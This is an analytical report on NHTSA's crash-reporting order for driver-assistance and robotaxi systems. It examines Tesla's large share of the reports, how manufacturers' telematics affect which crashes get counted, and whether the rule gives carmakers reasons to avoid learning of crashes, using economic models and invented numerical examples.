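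Honda told Reuters (in a story published by Carrier Management) that it had found no defects in its systems and had relied on unverified customer statements to meet the 24-hour deadline that then applied. It told the Associated Press that some of the crashes might turn out not to qualify once it had more data. Its 90 reports may therefore include crashes in which the system was off, and they leave out crashes whose drivers never contacted Honda.

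In its press release, NHTSA warned against using the data to compare the safety of manufacturers, citing differences in their telematics and the lack of mileage figures. Jennifer Homendy, the chair of the NTSB, told Reuters that the data release was a "fruit bowl" and that Tesla might be overrepresented because it collects so much data.

### The counts in 2026

Tesla's share of the industry's Level 2 crash reports has grown since then. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) merged NHTSA's current file with its archive and counted 3,763 Tesla crashes, about 85 percent of the total. In October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* put the number at nearly 4,000 and the share at about the same.

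The 85 percent figure is Electrek's calculation, not NHTSA's, and is best treated as approximate. Electrek kept only the latest version of each report, but under the older rules a carmaker and a supplier could each report the same crash. Any duplicates would probably inflate the other companies' total and make Tesla's share look slightly too small. The figure is plausible given Tesla's 70 percent share in 2022, because it implies that Tesla has filed about 86 percent of the reports since then.

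Electrek's count of 826 Tesla crashes in the first half of 2026 fits less well with NHTSA's forecast of 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year. If Tesla accounted for 85 percent of the total, the whole industry would be on course for about 1,900 in the year. NHTSA may have allowed for growth, and many June crashes had probably not yet been added to the file, but a difference this large is a reason for caution about both numbers.

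Tesla's reported crashes for January to June rose from 180 in 2022 to 261 in 2023, 269 in 2024, 476 in 2025 and 826 in 2026. More driving with the system could explain some of the growth, as Electrek acknowledges, and so could Tesla learning about a larger share of crashes. Tesla told NHTSA in 2025 that it had fixed the data-collection issue behind its late reports, so part of the latest increase may be crashes that it would previously have missed.

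Crash counts for recent months also keep changing. One update added 139 crashes to Electrek's earlier figure for May 2026, bringing the month to a record 207. NHTSA's previous file ended on 15 May, which probably explains much of the increase.

### Telematics, heavier use, or a worse system

One explanation for Tesla's share is that the company hears of crashes that other carmakers would miss. Electrek's investigation of fatal crashes supports this. Electrek matched Tesla's reports to local news by place, time and vehicle, and by mid-October had confirmed nine deaths in crashes whose public accounts had not mentioned driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, a car hit and killed a motorcyclist, and every news outlet called the car a sedan. In its report, Tesla identified the car as a Model X and said it had verified that driver assistance was engaged.

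A carmaker that relied on news stories would not have had notice that its driving system was engaged in any of these nine crashes. It might not even have known that the car in Moraine was its own. But Electrek started from crashes that Tesla had reported, so its list can't show how many fatal crashes Tesla or its competitors missed.

Drivers may also use Tesla's system more than they use other companies' systems. Honda said in 2022 that it had packaged its systems to sell more of them, and so had far more cars that could in theory be involved in a reportable crash than companies with a less aggressive strategy. But many buyers of these cars may seldom switch the system on. NHTSA officials said at the time that it was hard to find out how many drivers used the technology.

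NHTSA published a finding that counts against these explanations in April 2024, after its investigation of Autopilot. It wrote that Tesla's telematics "do not fully account for the difference in crash report trends" with other Level 2 systems. The agency gave no calculation of how much of the difference telematics does explain. The rest could come from heavier use of Autopilot, greater danger, or both.

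NHTSA based its case against Autopilot on what happened in each crash, not on crash counts. For 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path, the agency had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

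NHTSA also compared the designs and concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few limits on where and how Autopilot could operate. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver overcame the resistance, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested suspended lane centering and then resumed it automatically.

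This evidence depends much less on how many crashes each manufacturer learns about. If a driver had ten seconds to see a stopped truck and did nothing, that remains true however many crashes Honda never heard about. What manufacturers learn still affects which crashes the agency can examine. Tesla's telematics mainly detects crashes in which a restraint deployed, and these may be more likely than Autopilot crashes in general to involve hitting a plainly visible obstacle at speed. So 59 out of 109 is a poor estimate of how often drivers were inattentive across all Autopilot crashes, but it is good evidence that inattention was a problem.

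The review also shows that the number of reports corresponds only loosely to the number of system failures. NHTSA set aside 377, or 39 percent, of the 956 crashes it examined. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of these, the agency could not reach a conclusion in 131, and 81 were unrelated to Autopilot or happened without Autopilot fully engaged. The public can't sort Tesla's reports this way because Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of them, according to Electrek. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

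### How large a gap in capture rates would be needed

The Associated Press obtained some vehicle counts in 2022 that can be used to test the telematics explanation. Its story on the first release gives the figures for Tesla and Honda. The GM figures come from *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot*, which the South China Morning Post published a few days earlier.

| Company | Reported crashes | Vehicles with the systems | Reports per 100,000 vehicles |
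|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 273 | About 830,000 | 32.9 |
| Honda | 90 | About 6 million | 1.5 |
| GM | 3 | More than 34,000 | About 8.8 |

Tesla filed 22 times as many reports per vehicle as Honda. If both companies' cars had the same number of reportable crashes per vehicle, the share of crashes Tesla learned of would have to be 22 times Honda's. Honda would then have learned of fewer than 5 percent of its crashes, even if Tesla had learned of all of its own.

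Such a low rate is conceivable for a company that relies on its customers to report crashes. Only 2.6 percent of the relevant crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation reached the agency as owner complaints. Owners are presumably more willing to contact the manufacturer than the agency, because the manufacturer can pay a claim, but they also have to mention that the Level 2 system was on.

The calculation so far compares vehicles, and a crash is reportable only if the system was engaged. The gap in reports has three parts:

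22 = ratio of engaged miles per vehicle × ratio of crashes per engaged mile × ratio of capture rates

If a typical Tesla covers more miles with its system on than a typical Honda does, differences in capture rates explain less of the gap. For illustration, the next table assumes that the two systems are equally safe per engaged mile and that Tesla reports 70 percent of its reportable crashes.

| Engaged miles per Tesla, as a multiple of those per Honda | Ratio of capture rates needed | Honda's capture rate |
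|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 3% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 16% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 32% |

Tesla drivers could plausibly use Autopilot five times as much as Honda drivers use Honda's system, and Honda could plausibly learn of only one in six of its crashes. Together, these differences would account for the whole gap even if the two systems were equally safe. But if Tesla drivers used Autopilot only three times as much and Honda learned of one crash in five, Tesla's system would have about twice as many reportable crashes per engaged mile. The 2022 figures are compatible with either case.

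The comparison with GM needs a smaller difference, a ratio of 3.7, but it rests on only three crashes. A company with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 reports could have had three by chance, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 18. The GM figures also don't quite match, because the three crashes involved Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, or its other Level 2 systems, while the 34,000 vehicles are only those sold with Super Cruise. Ford had reported no BlueCruise crashes by then, but the system had just gone on sale, so little can be concluded from this.

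These figures leave out more than mileage. Drivers may use one system mostly on freeways and another in towns, where crashes are more frequent but less violent. A vehicle count at a single date gives the same weight to a car sold last month as to one that was on the road all year. And if some of Honda's customers wrongly thought the system was on, Honda captured fewer than 90 real reportable crashes, so the gap to explain is larger than 22.

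*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's share of the reports to the size of its fleet rather than to a higher risk per mile. Honda had seven times as many equipped vehicles as Tesla but filed a third as many reports, so fleet size can't explain the difference between these two companies, though the number of miles driven with the system on might.

### The break in the series in June 2025

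Since June 2025, a tow-away no longer triggers a Level 2 report on its own, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The change probably affected carmakers with connected cars differently from those without them.

A company that learns of crashes mainly through restraint deployments loses few reports, because a crash in which an air bag deploys is still reportable. A company that depends on its customers learns of the crashes they choose to complain about, including those in which the car was towed but no air bag deployed and no one went to hospital.

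To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that under the old rules the invented firms A and B each also had 500 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. Customers reported 10 percent of them, and firm A's telematics detected none.

| | Firm A | Firm B | A ÷ B | A's share of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with tow-aways | 474 | 150 | 3.2 | 76% |
| Reports without them | 424 | 100 | 4.2 | 81% |

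Firm B's reports fall by a third and firm A's by 11 percent, so A's share of the reports rises by five points even though the crashes themselves have not changed. Some of the increase in Tesla's share since 2022 may have the same cause. The real effect could be smaller, because seat-belt pretensioners also trigger Tesla's telematics reports and may fire in some crashes that only led to a tow. Tesla would then have lost some of its telematics reports too.

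Other changes in the third amendment also affect the count. NHTSA used to classify a crash by the system the vehicle had, and now classifies it by the type of system the company reports as engaged. If the company doesn't report a type, the crash goes into a separate file, outside the Level 2 charts. A carmaker that has only a customer's account is more likely to omit the type. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports, and the longer deadline gives companies like Honda more time to question a customer before filing.

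An analyst can make the old reports partly comparable with the new ones by applying the current criteria to them. This works for crashes with an air bag deployment, because the reports usually record deployments. It works badly for the rest, because Tesla lists the injury severity of most of its crashes as unknown. If such a crash involved a tow-away but no air bag deployment, an outsider often can't tell whether anyone went to hospital, and so whether the crash would still count. Using only crashes with an air bag deployment gives a consistent series for one company over time, but it is the wrong choice for comparing companies, as the example of firms A and B showed.

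### Robotaxis, driver assistance and human drivers

Robotaxi companies notice almost every contact, and until June 2025 they had to report nearly all of them. In the 2022 release, Waymo reported 62 crashes from a fleet of just over 700 vehicles, while Honda reported 90 from six million. Waymo said that a person was driving in a third of its crashes and that air bags inflated in only two. Probably few of Waymo's 62 crashes would have been reportable if the car had been a Honda with a Level 2 system.

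The same release lists 34 crashes for Transdev, the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Transdev had filed duplicate reports of Waymo's crashes, and that GM had done the same for Cruise. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, started with 1,692 robotaxi records from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 977 separate incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded a quarter of these because the incident was not a crash, did not happen on a public road or happened with the automation off, which left 736 crashes.

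Comparing these crashes with those of human drivers also requires correcting for the crashes that human drivers don't report. About half of all crashes in the United States, and a third of those with an injury, are never reported to the police. Waymo's studies correct for this in two ways. One adds an estimate of the unreported crashes to the police figures, assuming that they resemble the minor contacts robotaxi companies report. The other counts only outcomes that people nearly always report, such as serious injuries and air bag deployments, which leaves fewer crashes to analyse. Waymo's researchers found that, over 7.1 million miles without a driver, its cars had 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers, and 80 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

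The IIHS researchers reduced the robotaxi figures instead. They read each crash narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the 736. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these crashes involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. WardsAuto reports that Waymo's resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities.

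The result depends on this correction. Excluding Cruise's remotely supported cars, the researchers judged only 17 to 19 percent of robotaxi crashes reportable. At that rate, Waymo's 64 crashes correspond to roughly 340 to 380 in the General Order data, or about 7 per million miles. If that uncorrected rate were compared with police records, Waymo's crash rate would appear 65 to 85 percent higher than that of human drivers.

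The judgement about a reasonable person is subjective and relies on accounts the companies wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the narratives and checked the results against other fields in the reports. In 18 percent of crashes with an air bag deployment, the narrative never mentioned the deployment and the model classified the crash as not reportable. In 46 percent of crashes where the company had named a police agency, the narrative never mentioned the police and the model again classified the crash as not reportable. A method that relies on narratives alone will therefore find too few reportable robotaxi crashes. The IIHS researchers avoided part of this problem by counting every crash with a recorded air bag deployment as reportable.

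Towing is a poor measure of severity for robotaxis because companies tow any that can't resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When he treated every crash with a tow as serious, crashes while backing up seemed to make up ten times as large a share of the robotaxi record as of the human one. No backing crashes counted as serious when he included only tows of the other vehicle.

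Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so the method doesn't need mileage. Single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. The method still depends on capture rates, because a type of crash that people tend not to report will be underrepresented in the human data. A driver who hits a pole has less reason to call the police than one who hits another car. If that is the main distortion, Jang's figures understate how much smaller the single-vehicle share is for driverless cars.

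Rear-end crashes allow a more reliable comparison. Every ordinary two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so among human drivers the two roles are equally common, and an unreported crash lowers both counts by one. Among the more serious driverless crashes, Jang found that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. The IIHS rates imply a similar ratio of about one to seven, since Waymo rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did and was rear-ended 40 percent less often. The two studies share most of their robotaxi reports, so their agreement is stronger evidence for the methods than for the data. The comparison would be wrong if companies failed to notice or report crashes in one role more often than in the other.

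All these corrections adjust for crashes that human drivers don't report and for differences in severity. They can't add a crash that a robotaxi company never noticed. The IIHS researchers assumed that no fatal crash was missing from the data, because the media would have covered it. That is a safe assumption for deaths, but it would be much less safe for Level 2 systems, where the media may cover the death without anyone learning that the system was on.

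### Tesla's own safety figures

The General Order lacks mileage data, whereas Tesla publishes crash rates per mile for its cars. Its executives have used such figures to make strong claims. The chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk showed a chart with 85 percent fewer crashes.

In a letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, they objected that Tesla compared crashes with an air bag deployment in its own cars with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The second group is larger and includes many milder crashes. National figures for air bag deployments were available.

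Suppose human drivers have 100 tow-away crashes over some distance, and air bags deploy in 50 crashes over the same distance. Cars using an equally safe system will also have 50 crashes in which air bags deploy. Comparing those 50 with the 100 tow-away crashes makes the system look twice as safe as human drivers. If the manufacturer also misses a tenth of its air bag crashes because the cars sent no signal, it will count 45, and the system will appear to prevent 55 percent of crashes. Tesla's safety report acknowledges that it may miss crashes in this way.

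The senators also pointed out that Tesla compares its cars with an average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks recent safety equipment. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while the General Order uses a 30-second window. A serious crash ten seconds after the driver switches the system off is therefore reportable to NHTSA but is not counted as an FSD crash in Tesla's figures.

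Outsiders can't avoid these problems by dividing Tesla's General Order reports by its published mileage. The reports include crashes in which a pedestrian was struck or someone was taken to hospital but no airbag or other restraint deployed. Tesla's own figures leave these crashes out. Tesla also redacts the software version, so the public file doesn't show whether a crash involved FSD or Autopilot.

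Where people use a system also affects its crash rate. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, a 2023 paper by Goodall, re-examined crash rates that a manufacturer had published. The cars with the higher level of automation seemed to crash 43 percent less often. Once Goodall allowed for how much of the driving was on freeways, where crashes are rarer, the difference shrank to 10 percent. He could not compare the rates with those of the general public because the manufacturer had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

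### How researchers use the reports

Goodall (2023), in *Comparability of Automated Vehicle Crash Databases*, reviewed the main public databases of automated and ordinary crashes and similarly judged that their rates may be comparable "only with significant filtering and normalization, if at all." Lin and colleagues treat the General Order as a source for monitoring incidents and argue that comparing systems is a different task that needs its own design. Espeland (2026) states that *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, an NHTSA presentation on ADS crashes, offers descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

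Other researchers look for patterns within the reports. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used software to sort 2,703 records into groups of similar crashes and to find features that often occur together. Its data include the source of notice, which could help show whether a pattern comes mostly from companies with telematics but can't correct for crashes that companies never heard about. The study also pools Level 2 and ADS records. Since the ADS records include minor contacts that no Level 2 company had to report, a difference in severity between the two may come from the reporting rules.

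*Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) used 1,001 Level 2 records from NHTSA and 548 ADS records from California. It names the limited recording ability of some Level 2 vehicles as a weakness. How a manufacturer learns of a crash also complicates injury research, because reports based on telematics often lack an injury severity. If a researcher drops the reports without one, most of the remaining crashes may be ones that customers described, even though telematics revealed more crashes overall.

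Some published totals are doubtful even apart from whether manufacturers learn of every crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites more than 2,400 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and November 2023. Electrek's counts imply at most about 2,300 by the end of 2023, even if every crash that other companies ever reported happened before then. The larger figure probably includes multiple reports of the same crash.

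Police records don't depend on what the manufacturer knows, but so far they contain very little about automation, which limits their use as a check on company reports. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) examined Texas, where the police form asks for a vehicle's level of automation. From March 2023 to July 2024, officers recorded automation of any kind in 4,645 vehicles, or 0.23 percent of the roughly two million in crashes. They marked 11 percent of the 4,645, about 500 vehicles, as Level 2 and gave no level for almost half. Officers at the roadside usually have to ask the driver about automation, as does a carmaker without telematics.

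## Whether the rule gives companies reasons to avoid learning of crashes

The General Order requires a company to report only the crashes it has heard about, so a company that hears about fewer crashes files fewer reports. The argument that this encourages companies to avoid learning of crashes has four premises:

- Reports are costly to the company that files them.
- The duty to report covers only information the company has received.
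- The company can influence what information it receives.
- Failing to learn of a crash carries little penalty.

If all four are true, a company that cares only about profit has a reason to learn of fewer crashes than it would without the order. It may still want to learn of every crash if the information is worth more to it than the reports cost.

### What a report costs the company

Filing crash reports costs companies little. In May 2026 NHTSA estimated that compiling and submitting a report takes an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. It put the labour cost at $252.58 per report. Even if one company filed all 3,704 initial Level 2 reports that NHTSA expects each year, it would spend less than a million dollars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objected to the work of reading thousands of claims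 to find the reportable ones, and a company that receives less information has less to read. But no large carmaker would redesign its telematics just to save these sums.

A report can cost a company much more than the paperwork if it leads to an investigation. By December 2024 the government had received about 2,700 reports under the order, and these had led to 10 investigations, according to Car Dealership Guy News' *Trump transition team recommends ditching crash report law for AVs*. At that rate of one investigation per 270 reports, if an investigation cost a company a hypothetical $2 million on average, including legal work, engineering time and any recall, each report would have an expected cost of about $7,400 on top of the paperwork. Real costs vary widely. For example, a recall that needs only a software update can cost far less than one that brings every car to a service centre.

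Reports also differ in how much trouble they are likely to cause a company. A report of the tenth crash of the same kind may prompt an investigation, while a report of an isolated crash, or of one more crash in a series that NHTSA is already investigating, may change very little.

An investigation can be expensive even if it never proves a defect. In January 1983 NHTSA made an initial finding that the brakes of some of GM's 1980 X-cars were defective. The agency gave television networks a film clip of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988). GM then recalled about 240,000 cars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), found that GM did this to placate consumers after the bad publicity.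 The government sued anyway, and the trial took 113 days in court. GM won because the government had not proved that the cars were defective.

A company can make its reports less damaging by redacting them, as Tesla does with nearly all its crash narratives. The public then learns less from each report, so the company may have less reason to avoid learning of crashes.

### Tesla's opposition to the order

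Tesla's objections to the order suggest that it considers the reports harmful to its interests. Carrier Management (2024) republished a Reuters story on the Trump transition team's recommendation to end the order. According to the story, Tesla opposed the requirement and had reported more than 1,500 crashes, and three NHTSA investigations of Tesla stemmed from the data. A summary of the story by the financial site Barchart says Tesla argued that the rule unfairly targeted it and presented its crash data misleadingly.

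Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had spent more than $250 million helping Trump win the election. But Reuters could not determine whether he had any role in the recommendation, according to an extract of its story posted on the blog Joe.My.God. (2024). The transition team did not answer NPR's questions about the requirement (NPR, 2025).

Tesla's complaint has some merit. If buyers and journalists compare raw totals, every crash Tesla learns of makes it look worse next to a rival that learns of few. How much a report hurts a company's reputation therefore depends partly on how many crashes its rivals learn of.

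NHTSA did not follow the recommendation to end the order and only trimmed it. Its estimate of the annual paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208, partly because of the changes and partly because the agency revised its assumptions. In March 2026 it asked for comments on renewing the collection, and most of the 14 it received supported an extension. In May the agency left the order unchanged and refused to drop Level 2 systems from it.

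Tesla's opposition to the rule is weak evidence that it avoids learning of crashes, because it reports far more of them than any other carmaker. A company that needs its telematics data for other purposes may find it easier to oppose the rule than to stop collecting the data.

### How much a company can avoid receiving

The duty covers only information the company has received, since the order doesn't require companies to seek out facts. But the definition of notice is so broad that a company cannot escape the duty by choosing some kinds of sources over others, only by not receiving the information at all.

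A company has the most control over telematics, because its engineers decide which events make a car send a crash signal. Ford's telematics had no crash signal. The hypothetical firm A learned of 424 crashes through a signal triggered by air bags, and would have learned of only 100 without it. If each report cost the firm $8,000, switching off the signal would save it about $2.6 million a year.

Deleting data is less effective, because it doesn't cancel notice that the company has already received. But a short retention period can keep a company from connecting a crash to its driving system. Suppose a carmaker records when its Level 2 system is on and deletes those records after 30 days. Sixty days after a crash, a customer reports that the air bag fired but can't remember whether the system was on. The carmaker now has notice of the crash but no longer has the data to check. NHTSA could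 argue that the carmaker once received that data, but it would struggle to prove what the data contained.

The easiest way for a company to avoid notice is not to ask whether driver assistance was engaged, since it must have notice of that as well as of the crash before it has to report. A complaint form that omits the question will produce fewer reportable crashes than one that includes it, and so will a call-centre script that covers only the damage and the repair. The General Order doesn't require the question in either place. A company could also leave it out for an innocent reason, such as keeping calls short, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the aim was to avoid notice.

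Companies have much less control over what they learn from customers, lawsuits and news stories. They are most likely to hear about the worst crashes this way, because a death usually leads to a police investigation and often to news coverage or a lawsuit. A company could more easily remain unaware of a crash in which an air bag deployed but no one was seriously hurt. Even after a death, though, these outside sources may not mention that the system was on, as was the case with the nine deaths that Electrek traced through Tesla's reports.

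### The penalty for not learning

The General Order sets no penalty for failing to learn of a crash, but a carmaker that leaves crash data unread on its server for six months could owe millions of dollars in penalties. A carmaker that collects no such data and first hears of the crash from a lawsuit owes nothing if it then reports within five days.

Collecting crash data creates a legal risk, as NHTSA's audit of Tesla has shown other carmakers. A cautious lawyer might advise a company not to collect crash data until it has the software and staff to check them promptly.

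Ignorance is less of an excuse under defect law. In 1983, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in the X-car case that a manufacturer cannot evade its duties "by the expedient of declining ... to reach its own conclusion" about whether a defect affects safety. The court repeated this in its 1987 judgment in the case. NHTSA relies on that judgment for the rule that a manufacturer must act on a defect it should have identified.

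Under this ruling, a carmaker with 40 complaints about cars braking for no reason can't avoid a recall by telling its engineers not to draw conclusions from them. But the ruling is about drawing conclusions from facts, and it doesn't require the carmaker to look for more complaints.

NHTSA (2016) came closer to describing a duty to look for crashes in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technology, which says that manufacturers have a "continuing obligation to proactively identify safety concerns". But the bulletin presents the agency's views of its enforcement authority, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify how hard a company must look or what data its cars must send.

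NHTSA also has to prove a defect exists, which may be difficult without the data a company chose not to collect. The government can do this by showing a significant number of failures, under the precedents the appeals court applied in the X-car case. NHTSA said it had more than 4,000 complaints about X-cars, but the trial court held that drivers' accounts of skidding were not competent evidence of a brake problem, because a driver can't judge how a car distributes its braking force.

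Drivers' accounts might be stronger evidence in a case about a Level 2 system, because a driver can see that a car failed to slow for a stopped truck. But drivers are often wrong about whether the system was on, so NHTSA might still need vehicle data to prove a pattern. Defect law makes it riskier for a company not to know about crashes than the General Order alone does, especially if the company already has warning signs. The added risk is smaller for a company that has set up its cars and call centres so that few warning signs reach it.

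### What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied how disclosure rules affect what sellers choose to learn about their products. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found what they call a paradox, that a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary but might not if it is mandatory.

Suppose testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary and a seller says nothing, buyers suspect that it has tested the product and is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose every result, buyers infer from silence that the seller hasn't tested, so it can stay ignorant without arousing suspicion. This reasoning depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence and on sellers obeying the rule.

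*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that start out not knowing how harmful their products are and can each pay to find out. Buyers can't see whether a firm has done so. Information is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary, because the firm can publish good news and hide bad news, so more firms pay to learn than when disclosure is mandatory.

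An invented example shows how large this effect can be. It uses the paper's profit formula for demand that falls linearly with price. A product's expected harm is equally likely to be $2 or $6 per unit. The firm earns $16 million if buyers know the harm is $2, $4 million if they know it is $6, and $9 million if they expect the average of $4.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that learns the harm earns either $16 million or $4 million, an average of $10 million. It would earn $9 million without learning the harm, so the information is worth $1 million to the firm.

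Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that discovers a harm of $6 keeps quiet. Suppose half the silent firms are hiding this result and the other half have learned nothing. Buyers then expect harm of $5 from any silent firm, so it earns $6.25 million. A firm that learns the harm earns either $16 million or $6.25 million, about $11.1 million on average. The information is now worth almost $4.9 million. If learning costs $3 million, the firm will pay for it only when disclosure is voluntary.

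Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal the bad news they have. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Some information only helps its owner get a better price, so society gains nothing from the money spent acquiring it. Crash information is different when it reveals a defect that the company can fix.

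#### How well the theory fits the General Order

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can tell, at least some of the time, whether a firm has information. This assumption fits the order reasonably well, since NHTSA can demand records and penalise false answers. The argument also depends on it, because a company that could safely hide crashes from NHTSA would have no need to avoid learning of them.

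In the model, buyers treat a firm that has disclosed nothing under a mandatory rule as average. This assumption fits the General Order badly, because buyers may take a low number of reports as a sign that a company's cars are safer than average. If they do, the company gains more from not learning of crashes than the model predicts.

The model's result also depends on liability. It holds if firms are liable only for negligence, but not under strict liability, where firms pay for harm whether or not they were careful. Buyers then know they will be compensated, so information about risk no longer affects what they buy. But a report under the General Order can also lead NHTSA to open an investigation, which a company has reason to avoid even if it compensates every victim.

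Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a related problem in criminal law. If a company is liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them, monitoring employees deters some crimes but also uncovers others that might have stayed hidden, which the company is then penalized for. If the second effect is large enough, a higher penalty can lead the company to monitor less. The argument assumes that monitoring makes the government more likely to learn of the crimes, and that the company gets no reduction in its penalty for monitoring.

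Telematics resembles this kind of monitoring. It can help a company prevent crashes by showing what went wrong, but it also reveals crashes the company must report. The comparison is imperfect because a crash report is not a punishment and may concern a crash that was entirely another driver's fault. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) favour high penalties, reduced for companies that carry out compliance work. The General Order has no comparable reward for a company whose cars send a reliable crash signal, and the company has to file more reports because of it.

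### An invented company's choice

Suppose a company can choose its capture rate, q, anywhere from 0 (it learns of no reportable crashes) to 1 (it learns of all of them). It reports every crash it learns of. The information is worth 20q − 10q² million dollars a year, after subtracting the cost of collecting it. Each increase in q adds less value than the one before, because the company learns less from the later crashes. Each report costs the company $8,000, mostly because of the risk of an investigation. If there are N reportable crashes, the company's gain in millions of dollars is:

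20q − 10q² − 0.008 × N × q

As q rises, the value of the information grows at a rate of 20 − 20q, while the cost of the reports grows at a rate of 0.008 × N. The company gains most when the two rates are equal, which gives:

q = 1 − N ÷ 2,500

| Reportable crashes | Capture rate chosen | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.5 | 625 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 |
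| 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

When crashes double from 1,000 to 2,000, reports fall from 600 to 400. The company with 2,000 crashes and one with 500 both file 400 reports, so the number of reports doesn't show which has the more dangerous cars.

Without the order, reports would impose no burden, and a company with 1,000 crashes would choose to learn of all of them. The order leads it to miss 400, some of which might have revealed a defect, but NHTSA receives 600 reports that the company might otherwise have kept to itself.

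The capture rate a company would choose depends heavily on the cost per report. If each report cost only the $252.58 of labour in NHTSA's estimate, the company with 1,000 crashes would choose a capture rate of about 0.99, so the paperwork would have almost no effect on what it learned.

#### If more crashes make information more valuable

The example assumes that information about crashes is worth no more to a company with 2,000 crashes than to one with 1,000. This is doubtful, because a company with more crashes has more to fix, more claims to defend and more to lose if it overlooks a defect.

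If the value of the information doubled along with the number of crashes, the company would still choose a capture rate of 0.6, and its reports would double from 600 to 1,200. If the value rose by half, it would choose a rate of about 0.47 and file about 930 reports. Reports would fall as crashes doubled only if the value rose by less than about 14 percent.

A fall in reports is therefore an extreme result. But if crashes double and reports less than double, the capture rate falls, which is enough to make a comparison misleading. In the case with 930 reports, crashes doubled but reports rose by only 55 percent.

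The capture rate also can't fall below the share of crashes a company would hear about anyway. If customers, lawsuits and news stories reveal 30 percent of crashes whatever the company does, it can't choose a rate of 0.2. With 2,000 crashes, it would choose 0.3 and file 600 reports, the same number it would file with 1,000 crashes.

The example also assumes that the company knows how many crashes it has. A real company couldn't know the exact number without learning of every crash, so it would have to estimate it from its fleet size, past crashes or repair orders. It also couldn't adjust its capture rate smoothly from year to year, because changing a crash trigger may require new software or hardware in the cars.

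### Why a company may want the information anyway

Crash data can help a company improve its product. A company that learns of crashes late or never may keep selling cars with a fault that will cost more to fix later. A carmaker that sells insurance can also use crash data to set prices and check claims.

The data can also protect the company in a dispute, as when data from a Ford pickup contradicted a passenger's claim that the driver could not switch off BlueCruise.

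The X-car case shows that information about a company's cars can both hurt and help it. Before the cars went on sale, GM's test drivers had reported that the rear wheels locked under braking. NHTSA obtained the test documents, and the government used them in its case against GM. But GM won partly because accident data showed that X-cars were no more likely than other cars to be in skidding accidents. A company that expects its cars to compare well therefore has more reason to collect crash data than one that fears they won't.

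These are strong reasons to collect data, but some of them don't require the company to learn of crashes promptly. To defend itself against a claim, a carmaker needs data from one particular car, which it can often retrieve after the claim arrives. With an event data recorder that can be read only by cable, the company gets much of the legal benefit without learning of crashes that nobody complains about.

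Engineers can also learn a lot from data on ordinary driving. Ford evaluated BlueCruise using telematics programmes that transmitted no crash signal. The value of vehicle data to a company therefore does not reliably show how much it wants to know about each crash. A crash signal helps engineers most when the company would never otherwise learn of the crash, and these are also the crashes for which the signal creates a new duty to report.

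### Incentive and conduct

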